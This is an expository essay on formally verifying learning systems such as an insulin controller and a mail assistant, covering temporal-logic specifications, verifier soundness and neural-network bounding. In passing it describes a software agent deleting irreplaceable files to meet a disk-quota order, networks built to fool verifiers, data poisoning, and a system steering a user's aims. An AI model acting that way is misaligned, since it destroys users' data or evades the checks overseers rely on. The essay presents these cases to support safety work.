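# Proving what a learning agent will do: formal verification and trust in adaptive personal systems

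## Adaptive personal systems and what it means to prove something about them

An adaptive personal system is a computer system that acts for one person and changes its behaviour by learning from that person's data. Examples include an insulin pump that adjusts to its wearer and a language-model assistant that reads its user's mail and learns the user's habits. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, has a stated property in every case the assumptions allow. Industry already uses it widely on conventional hardware and software. Learning makes verification harder because a proof covers one definite mathematical object, and a system may become a different object as it learns. Gordon (2000) observed in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* that learning often makes an agent's behaviour much harder to predict.

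### Two systems and three ways of changing

One example is a simplified insulin controller, *the pump*, worn by someone with type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body stops making insulin. A sensor measures the wearer's glucose, and the controller chooses a dose at short, regular intervals. Over weeks, the controller adapts to how the wearer's body responds. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels, kidneys and nerves. Too much can lower glucose enough to cause coma or death, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

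*The assistant* is a language model inside a layer of ordinary software. It reads its user's mail and files, calls tools (programs that send a message, book a meeting or delete a file) and keeps notes on its user from one conversation to the next.

Each system runs a policy, a learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. The pump's policy maps recent glucose readings and past doses to the next dose. The assistant's policy maps a long text containing the request, the documents and the notes to the next stretch of text or the next tool call. During training, an algorithm produces the policy by adjusting the weights, the numbers inside a neural network, until the outputs fit the data or score well on some objective.

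An adaptive system keeps changing after it is deployed, whereas in older practice the policy was fixed once the product shipped. What a proof has to cover depends on how the system changes.

The most drastic change is to the weights. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) gives each simulated person a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. Each round trains the adapter on the person's new life events mixed with a sample of old ones. The policy is then a new function, and a proof about the old one does not automatically carry over.

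A system can adapt by changing its settings while its weights stay fixed. Standard insulin dose calculators use the same formula for everyone, with a few patient-specific numbers such as the carbohydrate ratio (how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers) and the correction factor (how far one unit lowers glucose). A pump that re-estimates these numbers every week adapts without retraining anything. This kind of adaptation is fairly easy to verify, because a verifier can treat the settings as extra inputs and cover their whole range in advance. The numbers themselves are the weak point, since *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes high uncertainty in them as the norm.

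Assistants mostly adapt through stored memory. The sample prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) place a list of memories about the user before the query, with an instruction to use the relevant ones. The assistant's behaviour changes because its input changes, while its weights stay the same. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, 2026) surveys designs that store what the assistant knows about its user as a graph, with relations, times and links to evidence. A fixed policy with a growing memory is still a fixed policy, so a proof that holds for every input would cover it, but those inputs include every memory the assistant could ever hold. How to describe that set without making it unmanageably large is an open question, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), which lists policies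 that depend on their own history among the field's unsolved problems.

Real systems mix these routes. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) classifies retraining, memory and reusable skills as forms of adaptation, and an assistant may well use all three in the same month.

### Proof, test and counterexample

A property is an exact statement about a system's behaviour that is either true or false. A specification is the set of properties that a system must have. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) quotes a definition of verification as establishing that a system conforms to its specified requirements. Formal verification does this by applying mathematics to a formal description of the system.

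Let f be the network, X the set of inputs it may receive and ψ the property its output must have. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the claim to be proved as "for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds". A test, by contrast, checks one x. If a dosing network takes five inputs, testing every combination of a hundred values for each input takes ten billion runs and still leaves the values in between unchecked.

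Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an x in X at which ψ fails. If the solver can show that none exists, the property holds throughout X. This is easy to confuse with testing that looks for failures and finds none. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls that kind of testing falsification and points out that finding no failures guarantees nothing. A verifier has to rule out counterexamples everywhere in X, including places nobody thought to test.

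Verifiers themselves can be good or bad, in two respects. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the usual definitions:

- A *sound* verifier declares a property true only if it is true. It never passes a pump policy that can exceed the dose limit.
- A *complete* verifier confirms every property that is true. It never withholds a pass from a pump policy that always respects the limit.
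- A *counterexample* for the pump would be one particular set of readings, say a low and falling glucose, at which the policy outputs more insulin than the limit permits.

Many tools give up completeness to save computing time. They calculate a region somewhat larger than the true set of possible outputs and check whether that region is safe. If it is, so is the network. If part of the region is unsafe, the check doesn't establish whether the network is safe. For someone wearing a pump, an incomplete verifier that rejects some good policies is better than an unsound one that can approve a bad one.

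Verification determines only whether the pump meets its specification, and validation determines whether that specification is what the wearer needs. An explanation gives a reason for a particular dose, and it can be correct even if the next dose is wrong. An audit is an outside examination of records, code and procedures, usually of only a sample of them.

### Assumptions, system, property

Notation aside, every result in formal verification has the same form: *under assumptions A, system S has property P*. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists the inputs to verification as a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and the output as a yes or no. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) adds that the purpose of specifying the environment is to make the assumptions about it explicit.

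*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) gives the most exact version. It defines an assumption as a restriction on what the engineer does not know: the system's states, how it moves from one state to the next, and how its sensors report. A positive verification result then implies that the property holds for the system under those restrictions, but implies nothing about whether it holds without them.

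For a personal system the environment is mostly a person, which makes A the difficult part. Classical verification assumes that the designer can supply an environment model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system will run. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) notes that a faithful and sufficiently precise model may be difficult or even impossible to provide. Physiologists have equations for glucose and insulin, but there are no comparable equations for the people who write to the assistant's user.

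Verification commonly relies on the unstated assumption that a network computes with exact real numbers. In practice the device rounds, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such features of the hardware and behave differently because of them, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These networks were built to be hostile, and an honestly trained dosing network is unlikely to contain such a detector. Still, they show that a verifier's claim to be sound also depends on assumptions.

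### One sentence, four claims

The sentence "the pump never overdoses its wearer" is neither true nor false until we specify what "the pump" means. It could mean the fixed policy, the closed loop of policy and person, the procedure that trains the policy, or the program around the policy. The sentence makes a different claim in each case, and "overdose" means something different too.

**The fixed policy.** *For every set of readings x in the stated range, the dose π(x) is at most L(x)*, where π is the current policy and L(x) is the largest dose that clinicians allow at those readings. This is a single-decision property, which constrains each output of the policy separately, for every input in a range. Marzari and colleagues call the methods for proving such properties step-wise and rate them the most mature in the field. A proof of this property doesn't rule out a series of permitted doses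 adding up to a harmful one, since insulin keeps working long after the pump delivers it. It also doesn't show that L is right for this wearer, and it no longer applies once the policy's weights change.

**The closed loop.** *For every starting state, every pattern of meals and every body that the environment model allows, the policy always keeps the wearer's glucose above the danger line.* This is a trajectory property, which means it covers the whole sequence of states that the system and the person pass through. It is much closer to what the wearer means by the sentence. It doesn't establish that the wearer resembles the model, and it too covers only the current policy.

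The closest worked example of these two claims involves an antibiotic rather than insulin. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to dose vancomycin, a hospital drug that harms the kidneys when its concentration runs too high. Each decision the network makes must satisfy one property, that the current concentration plus the highest rise the proposed dose can cause does not exceed the safe ceiling. An automated solver checks this for every input in range. A second proof, in the proof assistant Rocq (a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument), shows that in a simplified model of the body, *any* controller with this property keeps the concentration under the ceiling after any number of doses. This proof requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak. Earlier doses are then already wearing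 off when the next one arrives, so the concentration after that dose cannot exceed the level when it was given plus the highest rise it can cause.

A well-chosen property of a single decision can therefore imply a property that holds at all times, provided someone proves the implication. Splitting the work between Rocq and the solver also suits a system that adapts to a patient, because the Rocq proof holds for all patients and the solver rechecks the network with each patient's constants.

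The result has gaps. The model treats the body as one uniform volume, and the solver check covers only patients from 50 to 100 kilograms, which leaves out many people. The Rocq proof takes the solver's result as an axiom, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the whole proof, as Sirman and colleagues acknowledge. A controller that gave hardly any vancomycin would pass both proofs. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats an infection, since their purpose was to show that a network could meet the specification.

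A proof about the learning procedure would show that, for every record of data D the wearer could produce, the policy that training returns from D respects the limit L. An adaptive pump needs this guarantee because it covers next month's policy as well as today's. It is very hard to prove, and the best-known version is weaker. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) requires that Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where a is the training algorithm, a(D) is the policy it returns, g is a user-chosen measure of undesirable behaviour, and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. This constraint is a test of the training algorithm, not of any single policy.

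In their simulated insulin experiment, g compared the expected amount of low blood sugar under the new policy with that under the old one. Being no worse on average is a much weaker guarantee than never overdosing. If the old policy was dangerous, a new one could be equally dangerous and still satisfy the constraint. The guarantee also covers only policies that the procedure itself produces. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that such an algorithm cannot regulate a policy that somebody else has already trained, so a pump maker who buys a finished model gets no benefit from it.

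**The program around the learned part.** A proof about this program can establish that *whatever dose the policy proposes, the command that reaches the pump's motor is at most L(x)*. The component that enforces this limit is a shield, a checked piece of software that blocks or replaces actions of the policy that would break a property. The claim holds for any proposed dose, so no amount of learning can falsify it. That is a large advantage, but the claim covers very little. It leaves open whether the treatment is any good, whether L suits the wearer, and whether some other route to the motor, such as a button for manual doses, bypasses the shield.

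Shielding an insulin pump is harder than it looks because the shield can only withhold insulin. In the artificial pancreas of *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the fallback controller's only action is to switch the insulin off. A shield that waits until glucose is low acts too late, since the insulin already in the body keeps working. It has to step in while glucose can still recover without the pump's help. Working out when to do so requires a model of the body, so a shield doesn't remove the need to reason about the closed loop.

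For the assistant, the last of the four objects, the gateway through which it calls its tools, is the promising one because it is ordinary code. Present verification tools are far from able to prove anything about every text a language model might produce. Gordon's example of a property specific enough to check, "Never delete a user's file", becomes the claim that the gateway lets no delete command through, whatever text the model outputs. The corresponding claim about the model itself would have to hold for every email anyone might send.

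Marzari and colleagues list as an open question whether guarantees should apply to the policy, the closed loop or whole sets of possible environments.

### What "never" ranges over

A claim that something will "never" happen depends on its quantifier, the part that fixes which cases the claim covers. A small change to the quantifier can make the claim much stronger or weaker. Sirman and colleagues first write their safety property as a claim that *there exists* a list of doses that keeps the concentration below the ceiling at all times. A list of zeros satisfies that, so the claim rules nothing out. Their theorem does rule something out, because it states that the doses the controller actually picks keep the concentration below the ceiling *for all* starting concentrations below the ceiling, all times and all numbers of doses.

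A claim about the fixed policy holds *for every input* in a given range. A wider range makes the claim stronger, while a proof over a narrow range is easy but of little use. A claim about the closed loop holds *for every sequence* of events, including chains such as a missed meal after a large dose, which no list of single inputs represents. Its strength also depends on how long the sequences are. Many closed-loop tools can prove a claim only for a limited period, such as the next six hours, and not for all time, because their approximation errors accumulate with each step.

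A guarantee *for every possible training set* is stronger still in one respect, because it covers policies that do not exist yet. Sosnin and colleagues pursue it by tracking, through each step of training, a region that contains every value the weights could have reached, and then checking the whole region. Here "every possible" means every data set obtainable from the actual one by a permitted amount of alteration, removal or addition. A follow-up paper, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026), makes the analysis exact, but this takes more computing, and the experiments achieve exact certification only for small linear models. In both works the guarantee applies to a single random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. These methods suit questions about tampering, or about deleting one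 person's records. They fit ordinary life less well, because a wearer's next three months of glucose readings are not a slightly altered copy of the last three.

People misread the quantifier *with probability at least 1 − δ* most often, because it doesn't state what the probability is over. In the guarantee of Thomas and colleagues, it is over the draw of the training data. If δ = 0.05 and a maker runs the procedure separately for 100,000 wearers, the guarantee allows an expected 5,000 of them to receive a policy that breaks the constraint, and those 5,000 could have trouble night after night. It does not mean that each wearer has trouble on one night in twenty.

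A single claim can use both kinds of quantifier. Differential privacy, a standard guarantee against leaking personal data, holds *for all* pairs of data sets that differ in one record. For each pair, the *probability* of any given set of outcomes, taken over the algorithm's own random choices, must be nearly the same whichever data set the algorithm received. If an assistant were trained this way on its user's mail, the guarantee would cover all pairs of mailboxes that differ in one message, and an observer would have little chance of telling whether a particular message was in the training data.

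### A valid proof about somebody else

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, prove a very strong theorem about insulin control. Their controller is a fixed formula with no learned part. Under the theorem, glucose stays within the safe range, 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre in their simulations, at all times from the start, without meal announcements or calibration to the individual. The stated assumptions are that the body follows a three-equation model, four of its parameters lie between known bounds, glucose from meals enters no faster than a stated rate, and the errors in estimating the body's hidden state are bounded. For the error bound they use three standard deviations of the estimation error, which is a statistical figure and not strictly a bound. The theorem also requires certain starting conditions and a set of inequalities that the design must satisfy.

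In 300 simulated three-day runs of the model used in the proof, with varied bodies and meals, glucose never left the guaranteed range. Singh and colleagues then tested the same controller on a much more detailed simulator with thirteen state variables, as more papers of this kind should. With three meals a day, six virtual patients spent an average of 6.6% of the time above the theorem's upper limit, and the worst of them spent 10.4%. None fell below 70, and these are good results by clinical standards. They don't show an error in the proof, because the theorem doesn't cover the thirteen-variable model.

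A breach at the lower end of the range would matter more. The pump cannot withdraw insulin, so the proof that glucose stays above the floor depends on the body clearing insulin at or above a minimum rate once the pump has stopped. If a wearer's kidneys begin to fail and clearance drops below that rate, the pump cuts the dose to zero as designed, but the insulin lingers and glucose keeps falling. The theorem is still true, but this wearer no longer meets its condition, so it gives them no protection.

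No solver can determine whether assumption A holds, because that is a fact about a person and somebody has to measure it. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* is about monitors, components that check a running system for signs that an assumption has failed. On the pump, such a monitor would have little evidence. The sensor reads only glucose, so the monitor would have to use glucose readings, which the insulin has already affected, to infer a change in how fast the wearer clears insulin.

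## Stating what the system must do as a checkable property

A verifier needs an exact property, but people describe what they want from a pump or an assistant in ordinary sentences, such as "never overdose me," "warn me in time" or "keep my mail private." Most of these sentences have one of a few logical forms, and the form determines what a counterexample looks like.

### Temporal logic and six kinds of property

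Many properties concern the order and timing of events. To state them, engineers describe one run of a system as a trace, a list of what is true at each step. A step of the pump is one five-minute dosing cycle, and a step of the assistant is one tool call. Linear temporal logic adds to ordinary logic a few operators that refer to later steps of a trace:

- G p, "always p": p is true at this step and at every later one.
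- F p, "eventually p": p is true at this step or at some later one.
- X p, "next p": p is true at the following step.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". A system has a temporal property if its formula is true of every trace the system can produce. In the table, π is the pump's policy.

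| Form | Formula | Instance | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | G ¬p | The pump never delivers more than the limit in one cycle | One cycle over the limit |
| Response | G (p → F q) | Whenever glucose is below 70, the pump sounds an alarm | A low reading that no alarm ever follows |
| Reaching a goal | F q | From any high starting value, glucose comes back into range | A run that stays out of range |
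| Robustness | dist(x, x′) ≤ ε → dist(π(x), π(x′)) ≤ η | A sensor error of 5 mg/dL changes the dose by at most 0.1 units | Two similar readings with very different doses |
| Monotonicity | g ≤ g′ → π(g, h) ≤ π(g′, h) | A higher latest reading g, with all other inputs h unchanged, never lowers the dose | Two readings where the higher one gets less insulin |
| Privacy | m and m′ differ only in private content → out(m) = out(m′) | The assistant's replies to colleagues don't depend on the user's health folder | Two mailboxes, identical outside that folder, with different replies |

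The formulas for robustness, monotonicity and privacy contain no temporal operators. Each formula compares two cases, so a single trace can never refute it, and a verifier has to look for a pair of cases that does.

An alarm that sounds days late still satisfies a response formula that uses "eventually". If the pump runs indefinitely, no finite record can show a violation of that formula, because the alarm may still come. The wearer needs a deadline, which can be written with the "next" operator, X. The formula G (low → (alarm ∨ X alarm ∨ X X alarm)) gives the pump two further cycles, or ten minutes, to sound the alarm. "Eventually" is more useful for an assistant, because its sessions end. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, check temporal rules on assistants' tool calls. Under their definitions, a response rule stays undecided while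 the session runs and fails if the session ends without the response.

The order of the operators matters too. G F in_range means that glucose keeps returning to range, which is true even if it swings between dangerous highs and lows and passes through the range on the way. F G in_range means that glucose eventually enters the range and stays there permanently, but people who eat can't expect this because meals can push glucose out of range again.

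The formula for monotonicity ("more glucose, more insulin") varies only the latest glucose reading, because a good controller would violate the property if it also covered older readings. If the reading from half an hour ago were higher and the latest one unchanged, the wearer's glucose would be falling faster, which calls for less insulin.

The privacy formula is probably too strict for real use. An assistant that proposes meeting times has to avoid the hour of a hospital appointment, so its reply depends on something private. Differential privacy relaxes the formula's equality to nearly equal probabilities.

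### No access before authentication

Specifications for assistants often include rules about the order of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, gives the example that authentication must precede data access, and points out that a plan can read fluently and still break such a rule.

Suppose the assistant must log in to the mail server before it reads any mail. The natural formula is ¬read U login, where U means "until", and it requires ¬read at every step before the login. The trace *search the web, read mail, log in* meets this requirement at the first step but violates it at the second, where the assistant reads mail before logging in, so the trace is a counterexample to the formula.

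The formula also rules out harmless behaviour. If the user only wants a web search, the assistant never logs in and never reads mail, but p U q requires q to happen at some point. The usual fix is (¬read U login) ∨ G ¬read, which means that the assistant either doesn't read mail until it logs in or never reads any. However, this version allows the assistant to keep reading mail after it logs out, because a single login satisfies the requirement permanently. Adding G (logout → ((¬read U login) ∨ G ¬read)) repeats the requirement after each logout, so that each session needs its own login.

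| Trace | Basic | Lenient | Per-session |
|---|---|---|---|
| log in, read, log out | true | true | true |
| search, read, log in | false | false | false |
| search, search | false | true | true |
| log in, read, log out, read | true | true | false |

The per-session version still depends on what "login" means. If "login" is true whenever the assistant calls the login tool, then an attempt with the wrong password counts. Xiao and colleagues have separate basic tests for these cases. One is true when the agent calls a given tool, another when the tool's result matches a pattern such as "success", and another when a field of the call equals a stored fact such as the caller's identity. The last test also lets a designer rule out logging in as one person and reading another's mail. In all of these cases, a verifier would give the right answer for whichever formula it received.

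### From Asimov's law to a user's files

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994) made this a research problem in *The First Law of Robotics*, asking how a program that plans its own actions could obey the law with a reasonable amount of computation. In their main example, a user orders a softbot, or software robot, to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up.

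Weld and Etzioni gave the planner two kinds of constraint that capture parts of harm, without trying to define it. The constraint dont-disturb(C) forbids any action that makes the condition C false, even if the user's orders require it. The constraint restore(C) lets the agent make C false along the way, but C must be true again at the end unless that would conflict with the user's orders. For example, an agent that unpacks compressed files to search them should compress them again afterwards.

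For the softbot, C is the condition that every f is on tape or still exists as a file. When the planner considers deleting a document, it works out that the deletion would make C false unless the document is on tape. It can then add a step that copies the document to tape first, or drop the deletion and look for another way to free space. If there is none, it refuses the order.

Under this definition, every instance of C that is true when the order is given must stay true after every action, but the agent has no duty to repair what was already false. Dont-disturb constraints can therefore never contradict one another, since doing nothing satisfies all of them. The method also relies on strong assumptions: the agent knows the initial state completely, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a predictable effect. None of these holds for an assistant on a real laptop, because mail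 keeps arriving and the user keeps typing.

Gordon took up the challenge for agents that learn. She considered the First Law too general to implement directly and wanted designers to break it down into properties they can test on a system. Her example, never deleting a user's file, is an invariance property in temporal logic, written G ¬delete(f) for every file f that belongs to the user. Even a property this clear gives the wrong result in ordinary situations.

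Suppose the disk holds two identical copies of a photo. Gordon's rule forbids deleting either, although the user would lose nothing if one were deleted. Adding an exception for files that have an identical copy elsewhere is worse, because the assistant can check each copy against the other, find that both qualify and delete both. The property has to specify what survives, for instance that every photo or document the user had at the start still exists somewhere at every later step. This also prevents the assistant from overwriting the photo with an empty file, which Gordon's rule allows because the assistant never calls "delete". But the assistant then can't correct a spelling mistake in a letter unless it keeps every earlier version.

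If the assistant unpacks an attachment into a scratch folder, the operating system will usually list the user as the owner of the temporary files, because the assistant runs under the user's account. Read literally, Gordon's rule means the assistant can never clean them up. Weld and Etzioni's reference point solves this problem, because the files did not exist when the order arrived and so have no protection. But a document that the user saves while the assistant is working has no protection for the same reason. Weld and Etzioni's assumptions exclude this case, since in their setting only the agent changes anything.

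Suppose a user asks the assistant to delete a folder of old letters on Monday, then wants it back on Friday. Gordon's rule forbids the deletion. A weaker rule, that the assistant deletes nothing without a request, permits it. The user's regret isn't in Monday's trace, so no check the assistant runs that day can depend on it. A designer could instead require every deletion to stay reversible for thirty days. This would help a user who has second thoughts, but if the user deleted a letter from a clinic to hide it from someone who shares the laptop, that person might be able to restore it.

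### "Acts in my interest"

In all of these cases, the right version of the rule depends on what the user cares about. The formula G (act(a) → in_my_interest(a)) states this directly and its logic is simple, but a verifier needs in_my_interest to be defined in terms of things its model contains. The verifier's model of an assistant contains tools, arguments, results, permissions and counts, but not the user's aims.

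People leave much of what they want unstated. A user who tells the assistant to decline every meeting on Friday has probably not thought of that day's hospital appointment. People also want things that conflict. A pump wearer wants tight control of glucose and an unbroken night's sleep, but an alarm at three in the morning helps control glucose by interrupting sleep. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, a ranking of all possible states of the world, which would settle such trade-offs. They set it aside mainly because planning with one takes too much computing. Faster computers would ease that difficulty, but somebody would still have to supply the ranking, and it would differ from user to user.

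Users' aims also change, partly because of the system. Suppose the assistant learns that its user answers the choir's messages slowly, so it sorts them lower and lower in the user's mail. A year later the user has drifted away from the choir and is content. The sorting was fine by the user's present aims but did damage by last year's. If a specification refers to present aims, a system can meet it by shifting the user towards aims that are easier to serve. If it fixes the aims at the start, as Weld and Etzioni do with files, it holds people to wishes they may have outgrown for good reasons. Choosing between the two is an ethical decision that better logic would not settle.

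A defender of verification can accept all of this and reply that a narrow property doesn't have to capture the user's interest, as long as breaking it is almost always bad for the user, whatever else the user wants. Losing a thesis or taking a triple dose of insulin would serve hardly anyone's aims. Weld and Etzioni made much the same choice when they gave up the expressiveness of utility functions for constraints that a planner can check quickly.

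This reply is convincing for the assistant's files, despite the hard cases, because most of the repairs above are practical. It is weaker for the pump, because doing nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint. An assistant that does nothing is useless but mostly harmless, whereas a pump that does nothing leaves someone with type 1 diabetes without insulin. The pump's specification therefore also needs response and goal properties, which correspond to the second half of Asimov's law, about harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni made much less progress on that half. They expected users to find it "extremely annoying" if an agent stepped in to stop them from harming themselves. They also expected that an agent with incomplete information might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing its work.

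Adding duties to act also means the rules can contradict each other again. "Sound an alarm within ten minutes of any low reading" and "never sound an alarm between eleven and six" cannot both hold if a low reading comes during those hours. Formal methods are useful here even before anyone proves anything about the policy, because a solver can find the conflict from the rules alone. Xiao and colleagues run this kind of conflict analysis on their library of rules. The wearer and the clinician can then decide in advance which rule takes priority, instead of leaving the choice to the learned policy.

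Narrow properties are worth having because they set a minimum standard for the system's behaviour. But proving a dozen of them doesn't guarantee that an assistant will act in its user's interest, since a system told to free disk space can always cause some harm that the list omits.

### Translating plain language into formulas

Somebody still has to write the formulas, and few users know temporal logic. A language model could translate the user's sentences, but Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark were semantically correct, meaning that they expressed what the text meant and were not merely well formed. They warn that a verifier can approve an unsafe plan if the formula is wrong.

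The study behind the figure supports a narrower conclusion. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked language models to translate descriptions of small planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for automated planners. The problems came from three toy domains, in which a robot stacks blocks, carries balls between rooms or paints floor tiles. Some descriptions listed every fact ("b2 is on b3"), while others summarised, as in an instruction to turn every tower upside down. The researchers used templates to generate all of the nearly 146,000 descriptions, and about 16,000 of these formed the test set.

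Many different files can describe the same planning problem, so comparing the text of two files is not a reliable way to tell whether they match. Zuo and colleagues instead turned each file into a graph of objects and facts, added any facts that the goal implied but did not list, and checked whether the model's graph matched the correct one. When GPT-4o wrote the files without extra training, a planner could read 96.1% of them and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A planner could therefore have produced a valid plan for the wrong problem in about 70% of cases.

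The 34.2% is the score of another model, Gemma 2 27B, after training on examples from the benchmark, so the range reflects the difference between two models, not uncertainty about a general rate. Many of the errors came from models adding object types, which are common in published PDDL, to two domains that don't use them. Scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. The models date from 2024, and the task was to describe a starting state and a goal, which is quite different from writing a safety rule. Dantas and colleagues give the figure their lowest grade of certainty.

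Newer results for temporal logic are better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) showed six models two worked examples, then had each model translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times. They judged all 450 formulas by hand. The models' first attempts were right between 63% (GPT 5-mini) and 83% (GPT 5.2) of the time. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and Newcomb and Ochoa picked the requirements for their temporal content, but they still make it hard to treat one in four as the current state of the art.

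The models did well on requirements with an explicit structure, even long ones, but badly on permissions and exceptions. All 30 attempts were correct for a rule about retrying a failed connection until one of several stopping conditions occurred. Only 17% were correct for a requirement that allowed manual override except under two special conditions. A typical wrong answer had the form G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p), which means that whenever the mode is active and neither special condition holds, override is permitted next. When a special condition does hold, the left side is false and the implication is true whether or not override is permitted, so the formula never forbids it. Another requirement let only the person who started a call talk, while the others could only listen. The models often formalised only one half of it, and 27% of attempts were correct.

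### When users write their own rules

Personal rules tend to be difficult in this way. People tell an assistant who may see what, and with which exceptions, such as "You may forward invoices to my accountant, except the ones from my clinic." If a model makes the same mistake as with the override, the resulting formula permits forwarding the other invoices but does not restrict the clinic's. The assistant can then forward a clinic invoice without violating the formula, and the verifier will correctly report that the formula holds.

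The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of rules. If each translation has an 83% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten rules in a list are correct is about 16%. If each has a 63% chance, it falls to about 1%.

Asking for several translations and picking the best helps only a user who can tell them apart, which Newcomb and Ochoa think takes at least some familiarity with temporal logic. They suggest having the model explain its formula in words and drawing the formula as a timeline. But a model that mistranslated the requirement may well repeat the mistake in its explanation. Concrete cases are probably easier to judge. When two formulas differ in meaning, software can find a trace on which one is true and the other false. The user can then answer a question such as "May the assistant forward an invoice from your clinic?" without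 knowing any logic.

This works only if at least one candidate is right or the candidates are wrong in different ways. For the override requirement, four of the six models produced no correct formula in five attempts. If all five formulas leave the clinic's invoices unrestricted, no trace involving invoices will distinguish them, and whether to restrict invoices will come up only if the user thinks to ask.

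## Proving a property of a single learned decision

Once somebody has written the right formula, a verifier can try to prove that the policy satisfies it. The simplest proofs cover one output at a time, such as the dose the pump chooses in a single cycle. As before, f is the network and X is its set of inputs. Let Y be the set of unsafe outputs. The verifier must prove that f(x) is outside Y for every x in X. For the pump, X might contain every combination of readings in which the latest glucose is below 80 and falling, and Y might contain every dose above 0.1 units.

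Such a proof doesn't cover failures that build up over many cycles, but it requires only the network's weights and the two sets, not a model of the wearer's body.

### Searching and bounding

X usually contains too many points to test one by one, so verifiers analyze whole sets of inputs at once. Marzari and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

A verifier can treat the network as a system of equations and search for a violation, which is an x in X whose output lies in Y. Each neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is easy to handle because computers solve linear equations and inequalities quickly. The neuron then typically applies the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which is harder to handle because it isn't linear. But ReLU consists of two linear pieces. If t is positive, the neuron is active and outputs t, and otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The solver picks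 a piece for each neuron, solves the resulting linear problem, and tries another combination if there is no solution. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver rules out every combination, the property holds.

Alternatively, a verifier can compute bounds, as the incomplete tools described earlier do. It works out, layer by layer, a set that contains every output the network could produce from inputs in X. If this set doesn't overlap Y, the property holds. If the whole set lies inside Y, every input in X violates the property. If the set lies only partly inside Y, the verifier can't tell from these bounds whether the property holds.

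### A worked example

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x is the wearer's glucose trend on a scale from −1 to 1, and y is the size of the adjustment the pump makes to its dose. The adjustment must never exceed 1.5, so Y contains every y above 1.5. A person can see that the property is true because y is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1, but a verifier has to establish this by calculation.

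The simplest way to compute bounds is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value of each neuron. When x runs from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x). Adding the two intervals gives y between 0 and 2. Since 2 is above the limit, this bound doesn't show whether y stays within the limit. The bound is loose because y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, Landers and Doryab (2023) call intervals "non-relational" because intervals discard the relations between quantities that depend on the same input.

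Linear bounds keep those relations. If a neuron's input t can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the straight line u(t − l)/(u − l) lies on or above ReLU(t) throughout that range. With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives:

- ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2
- ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1. This proves the property, and in this case the bound is also exact.

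Plain intervals can also prove that y is at most 1 if the input range is split at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, −x is never positive, so ReLU(−x) is 0. ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1, so the sum y is at most 1. The other half is symmetric, so the same bound holds there.

A search reaches the same answer by checking the four combinations of active and inactive neurons. If both neurons are active, or both are inactive, x must be 0, so y is 0. If only the first is active, y = x, and if only the second is active, y = −x. Neither value can exceed 1.5 while x stays between −1 and 1, so no counterexample exists.

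Lowering the limit to 0.9 makes the property false. The linear bound is still 1, which is above the new limit, so it no longer settles whether the property holds. A search would find a counterexample such as x = 0.95. A bounding method would disprove the property by splitting the range into smaller pieces until it reached one, such as 0.92 to 1, where every output is above the limit.

### Branch and bound

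Modern verifiers combine bounding with splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the outputs over all of X and stops if the bounds prove the property. Otherwise it splits the problem into parts, bounds each part, discards the parts it has proved safe and splits the rest again. It finishes when no parts remain or when it finds a counterexample.

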